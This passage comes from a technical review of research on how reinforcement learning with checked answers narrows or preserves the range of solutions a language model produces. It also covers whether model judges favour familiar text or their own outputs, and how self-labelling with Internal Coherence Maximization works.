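where R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, G is the number of attempts in the group, and rank is 0 for the attempt that the current model finds most probable. With 32 attempts, the most probable one earns 0.75 if it is valid and the least probable one 0.99. Invalid proofs still earn nothing, so improbable nonsense has no advantage.

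GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a quarter of the attempts are valid and spread evenly over the ranks, the average is about 0.22, and the rarest valid proof is reinforced nearly one and a half times as strongly as the most probable one. Validity doesn't always determine the direction of an update, although He, Fried and Welleck say it does. If 28 of 32 attempts are valid and the four failures fall in the middle of the ranking, the average is 0.762. The most probable valid proof gets a reward of only 0.75, so training makes it slightly less probable. That may be useful on a theorem the model already proves reliably, and it is consistent with the training runs. With this reward and two passes over each batch, the number of different proofs per step fell at first and later recovered, whereas in the other runs it only declined.

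Their other remedy is to reuse each batch for more than one gradient pass. GRPO normally stops raising a rollout's probability once it has grown by a set factor, such as 1.2. Probable proofs reach that limit first, so a further pass mostly reinforces the improbable ones. Each extra pass adds about 70 seconds to a step that otherwise takes 190, and training became unstable with four. All the modified runs in the table also used a KL coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.02. That change alone stopped the decline at large k but improved little on the starting model.

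| Training | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

Each theorem was used only once in training, so these counts measure how well the model performed on theorems it had not yet trained on. On the 200 test theorems, the unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2 but substantially raised pass@k at large k.

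In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, training with the unlikeliness reward raised pass@32 on the test theorems from 78.3 to 84.3 percent and pass@128 from 83.1 to 88.8 percent. DeepSeek's version of the model, trained with GRPO but without that reward, reached 84.8 and 87.5 percent on the same theorems. The model trained with the reward was therefore half a point behind at 32 attempts and 1.3 points ahead at 128, a lead not much larger than the margin of error. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark, DeepSeek's version was slightly ahead at both. It also beat the starting model at 128 attempts on both tests, so GRPO training does not always narrow a prover, at least up to 128 attempts.

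### Problems whose right answers start out unlikely

Nguyen and colleagues studied how training on some problems affects performance on others, whereas rank bias concerns several answers to one problem. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below its starting value after about 300 steps and kept falling.

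Nguyen and colleagues' explanation starts from the effect of one update on an unrelated answer. To a first approximation, that answer's log-likelihood changes by the learning rate times the advantage (the reward relative to the group, which sets the direction of the update) times the dot product of the gradients for the answer in training and the unrelated answer. Rewarding one answer therefore makes the other more likely if their gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions. To track this effect, they had the untrained model write four answers to each training problem and followed the likelihood of the correct ones during training. The likelihood declined, and each update lowered it more as training went on, which they call negative interference. Pairs of checkpoints with more interference tended to have a larger drop in pass@128.

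They then split problems from MATH500 into those on which accuracy rose and those on which it fell. The untrained model had given correct solutions a high likelihood on the first group and a low likelihood on the second. This comes close to directly measuring the lower left cell (correct but unusual reasoning), though it compares different problems. Hard problems tend to have both unlikely solutions and low accuracy, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

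The same paper reports a rare case of models abandoning a recognizable method. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Language worked better on the training problems, and during training the models moved almost entirely to language. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, code had been the more accurate method. Pass@1 on Minerva still rose for all three models, but pass@256 fell for both Qwen models because they now used language there too. Language's better results on the training problems can explain the shift without any preference for likely text.

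As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's greedy answer is wrong and reverses the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers, so it rises by only about 0.01 when training eliminates a route that started with probability 0.01. The reversed penalty averages over the starting model's answers, so it grows without limit as the route's probability approaches zero. The table gives pass@k in percent at large k.

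| Model | AIME 2025: untrained | GRPO | SELF | Minerva: untrained | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.80 | 64.05 | 69.45 | 70.67 | 65.07 | 68.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.57 | 58.60 | 72.00 | 66.91 | 60.66 | 71.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 48.22 | 25.28 | 51.83 | 49.26 | 50.73 | 57.35 |

GRPO raised pass@1 in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but lowered pass@k at large k in ten. At large k, SELF beat GRPO in all twelve and the untrained model in nine. Its pass@1 was slightly lower in seven. Since SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, these scores don't show which change protects the rare solutions.

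### A Markov chain with common and rare steps

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, simplify the problem into one they can solve exactly. They treat reasoning as a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the current state, and most states have a few common next steps and some very rare ones. They call a route hard if it contains at least one rare step. In their example, a model can compare 3.9 with 3.11 by reading the digits from left to right or by doing arithmetic, but only arithmetic can settle whether 0.8 + 3.1 exceeds 2.11 + 1.0.

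They prove that GRPO and three related algorithms, without a KL penalty, eventually push the probability of every hard route below any given threshold. Questions that only a hard route can solve then become practically unsolvable. Two remedies prevent this in their model: discarding rollouts that have already become very probable, so that training concentrates on the rest, and keeping a KL penalty of suitable strength.

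This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that a route's chance of solving a random question is proportional to its starting likelihood, which builds in a close match between confidence and correctness. The second is that the simulated model cannot distinguish between questions of a given type, so it must use one mixture of routes for all of them. Under these assumptions, dropping the rare route maximizes average accuracy. A real model receives the question itself and could in principle use the arithmetic only in the cases that need it.

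Their simulation shows the downside of keeping rare routes. The table gives the percentage of outputs of each type in a task where the common route solves 73 percent of questions and the best rare ones solve 13 percent.

| Training | Common valid route | Rare valid routes | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.67 | 8.07 | 70.27 |
| REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method | 94.33 | 3.43 | 2.23 |
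| Rejecting very probable rollouts | 49.62 | 17.42 | 32.97 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.47 | 16.27 | 37.27 |

These figures imply an accuracy of about 69 percent with REINFORCE and at most 38 percent with rejection. Bu and colleagues also steered the untrained model away from its default route during generation by sampling each step according to a softened estimate of future success. Rare valid routes then made up 36.1 percent of outputs, a large gain on the hard type of question, but nearly half the outputs were still invalid. In this model at least, protecting rare reasoning substantially lowers accuracy when only one answer is drawn.

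### Treating right and wrong answers differently

Gai and colleagues try to avoid that drawback by encouraging variety only among correct answers. Their method, differential smoothing, subtracts γ log p from the advantage of a correct answer, where p is the answer's likelihood and γ is a small positive constant. Because log p is negative, this adds a bonus that is larger for less likely answers. For wrong answers they add a similar term, which penalizes improbable errors more than probable ones. In the fully optimized solution, with γ equal to half the strength of the KL penalty, a 4-to-1 ratio between two correct answers becomes 2 to 1. Longer answers have lower likelihoods and so get a larger bonus, which means the method may favor long-winded solutions as well as original ones.

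In their comparison with an untrained model, ordinary GRPO was ahead by 9.49 points at one attempt and by 0.71 at 2,048. It fell behind between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts and was 3.80 points behind at 8,192. Differential smoothing was ahead throughout, by 12.73 points at one attempt and 1.60 at the end. Between 16 and 128 attempts, the two methods were within half a point of each other, with GRPO slightly better.

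Gai and colleagues also suggest that earlier advice about entropy conflicted because the effect of an entropy bonus depends on how many distinct correct solutions a problem has. In their experiments on four tasks, the bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0 points on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 solutions per problem, and by 6.0 on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1.0 point on an arithmetic game with an average of 6.5 solutions and by 3.4 on a harder version with 15.7. Four tasks are few, but the pattern makes sense, because variety cannot help much when a problem has only one correct solution.

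*Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProGRPO, a likelihood reweighting method that does nearly the opposite of RLSC, the sequence-probability reward Li had proposed earlier. ProGRPO computes the model's typical probability on the least certain fifth of the tokens in an answer, does the same for the question, and adds 0.3 times the difference (question minus answer) to the advantage. Leaving out the other tokens keeps routine text, on which every answer looks confident, from obscuring the signal. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

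| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ProGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 / 57.1 | 37.6 / 54.7 | 43.3 / 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2 / 62.9 | 47.9 / 63.1 | 52.7 / 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.3 / 77.3 | 49.4 / 76.1 | 58.3 / 78.3 |

The size of the coefficient matters. For Qwen2.5-7B, a coefficient of 1.0 lowered pass@32 to 56.2, barely better than GRPO. ProGRPO softens the penalty for improbable wrong answers while differential smoothing strengthens it, yet both improve on GRPO. The useful part is probably the bonus for improbable correct answers, which both methods share.

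Li and colleagues report that ProGRPO's correct solutions to the 2024 AIME are less alike than GRPO's, with an average text similarity of 0.92 against 0.97. But they pooled solutions to all the problems, and ProGRPO solved 16 of the 30 problems within 32 attempts, while GRPO solved 8. Solutions to more problems will differ more even if the model has only one method for each problem.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UloRL* that variety disappears because training keeps reinforcing tokens the model has already mastered. In correct answers, they skip training on any token to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.99. Each such token has a tiny gradient, but a long solution contains thousands of them. Always skipping them made entropy rise continually, so Du and colleagues do it only when entropy drops below a target. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9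 to 82.8 percent with this selective skipping and to 78.6 percent without it. They report average accuracy and entropy but not pass@k, so it is unclear whether rare solutions survived.

### Learning mainly from wrong answers

A model can also learn mostly from its failures. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues in which penalizing wrong answers alone improved pass@k at every k, while rewarding right answers alone reduced diversity. In theory the two schemes should be equivalent, because rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant, and adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the expected gradient.

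The difference must therefore arise from finite samples or from details such as clipping. A likely explanation is that a reward favors only the few correct answers that were sampled, whereas a penalty takes probability from one wrong answer and spreads it over all other answers, including correct ones that were not sampled. Nguyen and colleagues point out, however, that most of the freed probability goes to answers that were already likely, whether right or wrong.

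Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as an evaluator that rates two candidate solutions, with graded rewards from 1 down to −2. GRPO can reinforce a failure under such rewards, because a wrong judgment that earns −1 has a positive advantage if the group's average is −1.125. CoRPO never lets the baseline fall below a threshold, here zero, so the same judgment gets an advantage of −1. With CoRPO, rewards contributed only about 0.3 times as much to the loss as penalties did early in training.

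An evaluator trained on code with CoRPO scored 90.1 percent pass@16 on mathematics, compared with 88.8 percent for one trained with GRPO. On code, it did slightly worse, at 87.2 percent against 87.8. The differences were even smaller for an evaluator trained on mathematics and tested on code. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the average reward is never below zero and a threshold of zero changes nothing, so the result has little bearing on ordinary training on checked answers.

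### Does checked training narrow a model?

The wider dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), in which Yue and colleagues found the crossover in several models. They concluded that training on checked answers mostly concentrates a model's output on correct answers it could already produce, and can shrink the set of problems it can solve at all.

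One objection to the measure is that lucky guesses can raise scores at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts on 64 percent of problems. Models don't guess uniformly, but an untrained model with scattered answers can still gain points this way without reasoning well. This weakens the evidence from mathematics competitions, including much of Nguyen and colleagues'. The objection doesn't apply to the Lean experiments, where a guess almost never passes, so He, Fried and Welleck's crossover is the best single piece of evidence that real solutions become harder to sample.

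The best-known response to this narrowing is to train for longer. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues attributed it to training runs that were too short and base models that had specialized too much during pretraining, and argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Longer training cannot be enough by itself, because in Nguyen and colleagues' runs pass@256 got worse the longer training lasted. A long run probably helps only if something keeps the model from losing its rare solutions.

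Results from the modified methods are a stronger reply. SELF, differential smoothing and ProGRPO all use checked answers, and in most tests all three scored higher than the untrained model at the largest k. Ordinary GRPO doesn't always narrow a model either. DeepSeek's prover is one example, and another is the small Qwen model that Lee, Kim and colleagues trained, whose pass@32 rose even as its range of methods shrank. In Li and colleagues' programming tests, GRPO raised pass@16 from 48.0 to 53.8 percent.

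The question is still open in 2026, but it has become more specific. In a 2026 workshop paper, Bu and colleagues still treat it as established that such training reinforces existing paths. They argue that exploration helps anyway because it keeps a model from forgetting rare paths it already has. In February 2026, Li and colleagues again found a loss at pass@32 for two of three models under GRPO, then reversed it with a small change to the advantage. Narrowing therefore looks like a common result of particular recipes rather than a consequence of checking answers. It is harder to test whether any of these recipes adds reasoning that the base model could not have produced at all, since no finite number of attempts can prove that a solution had zero probability.

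### New constructions from frontier models

All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Much larger models have since produced mathematics that specialists regard as original. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is NP-hard. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

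The narrowing of small models therefore doesn't show that trained models cannot reason in unusual ways. But a construction that is new to mathematicians may have been probable for the model that wrote it, and we can't tell from a finished proof how many attempts failed before it. We also can't tell which training choice preserved the ability, if any single choice did. A bonus for rare solutions, longer training, greater size and a wider search when the model is used could each have contributed. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train versions of one large model that differ in a single choice and compare how often each finds the rare proof.

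## Tests of whether judges favor familiar text

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask a language model to judge it. If the judge favors text to which it assigns high probability, its scores bring likelihood back into training, even though nobody chose likelihood as the reward. A correct argument would then lose points for being unusual.

Much of the evidence comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, so a judge that favors familiar text would also show self-preference. But a judge could favor its own answers for other reasons too, so judges may favor familiar text even if familiarity doesn't explain all self-preference.

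### Comparing verdicts with perplexity

In the usual test, researchers show the judge a question with two answers, A and B, and record the probabilities it gives to the letters "A" and "B" as its verdict. They swap the answers, ask again and average the two results, because many judges favor whichever answer comes first. Then they measure each answer's perplexity by running it through the same model as if the model were writing it. If familiarity matters, the judge should choose A more often when A has the lower perplexity. Good answers may also be easier to predict than bad ones, so the test needs a separate measure of quality.

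In May 2024, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* that model judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text that is familiar to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024, argued that self-preference exists because judges favor such text, whoever wrote it. The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. They grouped the response pairs by difference in perplexity and, within each group, compared how often the judge and the human voters chose response A. Four of the six judges reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested later. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the original six also treated their own responses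 much like those of other models.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models Wataoka and colleagues measured. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so their evidence linking self-preference to familiarity comes from other models, most of which showed much less self-preference.

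Human votes are also an imperfect control for quality. Suppose the more predictable response is better in 80 percent of the pairs in a group, and each voter picks the better response 75 percent of the time. People would then choose the predictable response in 65 percent of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it in 80 percent, and so would look biased despite making no mistakes. Voter error is unlikely to explain the results for early models such as Vicuna and Koala, but it could matter for stronger judges.

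### How much of self-preference familiarity explains

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a connection. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare responses to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own output, so any favoritism was toward related models. A family's responses received 55.1 percent support from the judge of the same family and 48.3 percent from the other judges. Responses from the judge's own family were also more predictable to it, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for the other responses.

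Awuni and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of the verdicts that accounted for each family's overall strength, response length and similarity of style. A shared family raised the odds of support by about 35 percent. When they added the difference in likelihood, that figure dropped to about 12 percent, and the family coefficient shrank by 61 percent. They don't claim that likelihood causes 61 percent of the effect. Related models share habits of wording and layout, and a judge might favor those habits directly, with likelihood only a sign of them.

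Two features of this study limit what it can show about reasoning. Awuni and colleagues computed likelihood from the first 400 characters of each response, so an unexpected step later on would not affect it. They also controlled for quality mainly through the average strength of each family rather than the quality of each response. As a check, they had two people label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. The annotators agreed on only 266 pairs, and adding those labels did not change the family effect.

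Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. On LiveCodeBench, they asked judges whether a program would pass each of its tests. For tests that the programs failed, they measured how often a judge said its own programs would pass, and divided this by the rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the rates were 28.8 and 13.0 percent, a ratio of 2.21.

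To see whether familiarity explained the bias, they sorted all outputs into quarters by their perplexity for each of nine open models. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (a programming test), 1.03 on HealthBench (a test of medical advice) and 0.94 on IFEval (a test of following simple instructions). If perplexity fully explained the bias, the ratio should be close to 1 among outputs of similar perplexity, so the programming result suggests another cause. However, a quarter of all outputs covers a wide range of perplexity, and the judge's own programs probably had lower perplexity than the others within that quarter, so part of the 1.48 could still come from familiarity. The other three quarters provide little evidence because few of a judge's own outputs fell into them.

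The LiveCodeBench comparison held correctness fixed by counting only verdicts on tests that the program actually failed. The ratio therefore measures only undeserved passes. A judge that regularly failed correct programs because they used an unfamiliar algorithm could still have a ratio of 1.

Testing judges in several languages is another way to separate familiarity from other preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, sometimes with the two answers in different languages. They measured the perplexity of an answer's content by having GPT-4.1 rewrite it in the judge's usual phrasing and counting only the tokens that carried the answer.

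In the detailed analysis of English and Chinese answers, the correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English, so language had an effect beyond perplexity. This effect was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

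Even this modest correlation may overstate how much judges favor familiar text. One answer in every pair was wrong, and a judge that is accurate on the subject should assign the right answer a higher likelihood and also vote for it. This would produce a negative correlation even if the judge had no preference for familiar text. Comparing two right answers would remove this problem, but multiple-choice questions have only one.

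### Separating bias from quality and guesswork

A good model that votes for its own answers may be right that they are better. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own family's responses with its support for other families' responses, Qwen appeared strongly biased, with a score of 0.160, and Yi appeared unbiased, at −0.004. This comparison was misleading because Qwen's responses were the best overall and Yi's were the worst. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's responses, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076.

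*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a reference verdict from the judge's own, using the combined votes of three strong models as the reference. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model 52.3 percent of the time. The reference judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen was not overrating itself. The reference verdicts matched human ones on 74 of the 100 pairs checked.

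In another test, a separate model rewrote both candidates' answers in the same lively style. Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4, so much of the bias seems to come from wording. A judge that reacts mainly to wording might assess an unusual argument fairly if it is written in ordinary prose.

Comparing a judge's votes with a reference verdict does not separate self-preference from poor judging. To separate them, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start with questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for it anyway. They then replace that answer with one from another model that also lost to the same rival, and record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement. The difference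 between the two probabilities is a narrower measure of self-preference. The table gives results in percent for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 42.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
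| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |

Across 37,448 comparisons on several tasks, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained after this subtraction. Most of the measured self-preference came from judges making mistakes on questions they could not answer well themselves. In about half of the experiments, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

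The comparison also helps resolve a disagreement about how self-preference changes with model size. Chen and colleagues found that it shrinks as models grow, and their smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a bias of 41.7 points. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, a model of the same size gave its own inferior AlpacaEval answers 49.8 percent of its vote and other models' inferior answers 50.0 percent. It was choosing almost at random, and random choices look like strong self-preference when a model's own answers are nearly always worse. With the effect of guessing removed, the larger models in the table have the larger bias.

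However, the substitution can hide a preference for familiar text. If a judge voted for any wrong answer that reads smoothly, whoever wrote it, its vote would stay the same after the substitution and its measured self-preference would be zero. Wataoka and colleagues' claim predicts roughly this result, except that a judge's own answers should keep a small advantage because they are usually the most predictable to it. The low figure of 10.4 percent is therefore evidence against a special preference for the judge's own answers, but not against a preference for familiar text. Measuring the judge's perplexity on the original and substitute answers would distinguish the two preferences.

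*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poses the clearest difficulty for the familiarity account. It compares only responses of about equal quality. Two strong models scored every response from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of 20 judges saw every pair in both orders. The measure of self-preference is how often a judge chose its own response in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated response in both orders when neither was its own.

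LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3 percent, against a baseline of 42.2 percent, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three had a bias close to zero. If familiarity dominated their judgments, nearly all of them should have favored their own responses, since a model's own text is generally the most predictable to it.

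A score near zero does not always indicate a fair judge. Llama-3.2-3B chose the designated response in both orders in only 0.7 percent of the baseline pairs, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on position. "Equal quality" also depends on how the two scoring models rate answers. If both score unconventional answers too low, an unconventional answer in an "equal" pair may be the better one, and the method could not detect a bias that all the models share.

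### Typical text and human raters

A shared bias could come from people. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that human raters reward text for being typical as well as for being good, and that this bias enters the preference data developers use to train reward models. They describe a rater's reward as the true value of an answer plus α times its log-likelihood under a base model. They estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately, by comparing responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so among responses rated equally correct, people tended to find the more typical ones more helpful.

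By the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to p₀^(1+α/b) × e^(r/b), where r is the true value and b is the strength of the penalty. A human preference for typical text therefore sharpens the model just as an explicit likelihood reward would. With α and b both 0.57, the exponent on p₀ is 2, and two equally good answers whose probabilities start at 4 to 1 end at 16 to 1. But the result depends heavily on whether α multiplies the total log-likelihood or the average per token. With the average, the exponent for 100-token answers is only 1.01, and the ratio stays close to 4 to 1.

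Responses matched on correctness can still differ in other kinds of quality. A typical response may be clearer or better organized, which are good reasons to call it more helpful, so α probably reflects both bias and real merit. If the bias is real, it also affects how to read Wataoka and colleagues' results. They measured how much more strongly judges react to perplexity than people do, so their measure excludes any preference for typical text that judges and people share.

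### Valid but unconventional solutions

Mathematical proofs are better for testing whether judges treat unusual reasoning unfairly, because a valid proof deserves full marks whatever method it uses. But the grading instructions themselves often treat unusual methods differently. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt that awards 7 points for any complete and rigorous solution. An incomplete solution can earn 1 point for substantial progress, but generally only if the guidelines mention that progress. A half-finished proof that uses a new method will therefore probably get nothing, even if it is as far along as a standard one that might get the point.

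The rules in *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, accept alternative steps that are equivalent to those in the rubric, but give no credit for incomplete ones. The more lenient prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform, instructs the judge to match the steps of a different but valid method to equivalent points in the rubric, and not to deduct marks automatically for a missing rubric step.

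Rules for human graders can also favor familiar text. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a study of model-written proofs, told its graders to reject any proof that cites an obscure theorem they could not immediately find online. This is a sensible guard against theorems invented by models, but it also causes graders to mark some valid proofs wrong because their methods are little known. A judge trained to match these labels would learn to do the same.

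A reference solution helps a judge notice errors in a polished proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a judge working without a reference solution or marking scheme overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. Of 20 inspected cases with the largest disagreements, 80 percent were polished proofs with fundamental logical errors.

A reference answer can also lead a judge to reject reasoning that differs from it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to find faulty clauses in a services agreement. The agent and the human expert flagged the same clause, a revenue target. The agent's reason was that the contractor could not control revenue, while the expert's was that such a clause belongs in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent's explanation because it did not resemble the expert's.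 This is a clear example of a judge penalizing correct reasoning for being different, but it is a single case, and the mismatch with the reference can explain the result without assuming that the judge found the reasoning improbable.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026), which examines why leading judges struggle with real human reasoning in mathematics, reports errors in the opposite direction. In its worked cases, judges gave too many points to solutions that followed a plausible path or reached the right result, sometimes even after naming the key error. If unfamiliarity were the main influence, judges should have been too harsh on human work. Accuracy also varied widely between judges even when models wrote all the solutions. On 224 model-written solutions, the mean squared error was 1.24 for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.12 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

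None of these studies compares a judge's scores for familiar and unusual reasoning when both are correct, while also measuring likelihood. Such a test could start from problems with several valid proofs, ideally ones that a proof assistant has checked. Researchers would rewrite the proofs in a uniform style and length, measure the probability the judge assigns to each method, and have the judge score the proofs without a reference solution.

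These tests would also need flawed versions of every proof. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of valid familiar proofs and 70 percent of valid unusual ones. If it also accepts 40 percent of flawed familiar proofs and 15 percent of flawed unusual ones, it can tell valid from flawed about equally well in both groups but is stricter with unusual proofs. Separate passing marks for the two groups could correct that. If it instead accepts 40 percent of the flawed proofs in both groups, it is worse at recognizing validity in unusual proofs. Lowering the passing mark for those proofs would let more valid ones through, but it would also raise the share of flawed ones accepted above 40 percent.

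## Experiments that train judges on their own labels

A prompted judge keeps its existing biases. Training can change them, but it requires labels showing which answers are good. Where people cannot supply those labels, some methods have the model label answers itself and then train it on those labels. This risks making the model's existing preferences the standard it learns from. If a policy is then trained on the judge's scores, it learns those preferences too.

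### How Internal Coherence Maximization chooses labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole collection of items together. An item might be a mathematics question with a proposed solution, labelled "true" or "false".

The main part of ICM's score is mutual predictability. To compute it, ICM hides one label, prompts the pretrained model with all the other items and their labels, and records the log-probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every item and adds up the results. The sum is high when the model can predict each label well from the rest, as happens when the labels all follow one rule that the model recognizes.

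Labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same, so ICM adds a consistency rule. Two different answers to one question cannot both be true, nor can both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The full score is α times the mutual predictability, minus the number of contradictions, with α usually set to 50.

Subtracting contradictions is not enough to rule out useless labels. Suppose 100 items form 50 pairs of opposite claims. If every label is "true", the model might guess each hidden label with probability 0.99, which gives a sum of −1.0. Correct labels that it guesses with probability 0.8 give a sum of −22.3. Multiplied by 50, these become −50 and −1,116. The formula counts each contradiction twice, so it subtracts only 100 from the first score, and the useless labels still win easily. Wen and colleagues did find that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions,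 so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few items, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, usually an unlabeled one that is logically related to labeled ones, and give it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent combination for the two items and choose the one with the highest score.
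4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The search can return to items it has already labeled, so it can correct early mistakes. It takes about two to four steps per item.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates ICM to a search for the behaviors with the highest joint likelihood under the pretrained model. ICM uses the likelihood of the labels, so it favors verdicts that fit a pattern to which the model already gives high probability, and doesn't directly favor fluent solutions.

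Such a pattern could still work against unusual reasoning. Suppose ten solutions use a strange method, and eight of them are wrong. If all the labels are correct, the model might assign each a probability of 0.75, and the log probabilities would sum to −2.9. If all ten are labeled "false", it might assign each label a probability of 0.95, for a sum of −0.5. The search favors the higher sum, so it would reject the two correct solutions too. The consistency rule would not prevent this, because it forbids two different answers from both being true but allows both to be false. Wen and colleagues did not sort solutions by method, so their results don't show whether this happens.

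### What ICM achieves

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 2,000 to 2,600 ICM labels per task and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Recognizing true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
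| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the reference labels are the true ones, and ICM came within about a point of their results. For Alpaca, the reference labels come from single human annotators, and ICM did better than those labels. Another task was to guess which of two blog posts had a male author. ICM reached about 80 percent accuracy, the same as with true labels, while people reached 60 percent.

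The GSM8K result is weak evidence of how well a judge trained with ICM grades unusual methods. To produce the true labels, Wen and colleagues had another language model compare each solution's steps with the steps in the dataset. That model may have marked some valid solutions wrong because their steps were different. A judge trained with ICM could match those labels while making the same mistake.

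Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with true labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same overall accuracy. The ICM labels worked much better, probably because their errors follow the model's own understanding of the task. Random errors tend to cancel out during training, but if a model consistently misjudged one kind of argument, its labels would repeat that mistake and training would reinforce it.

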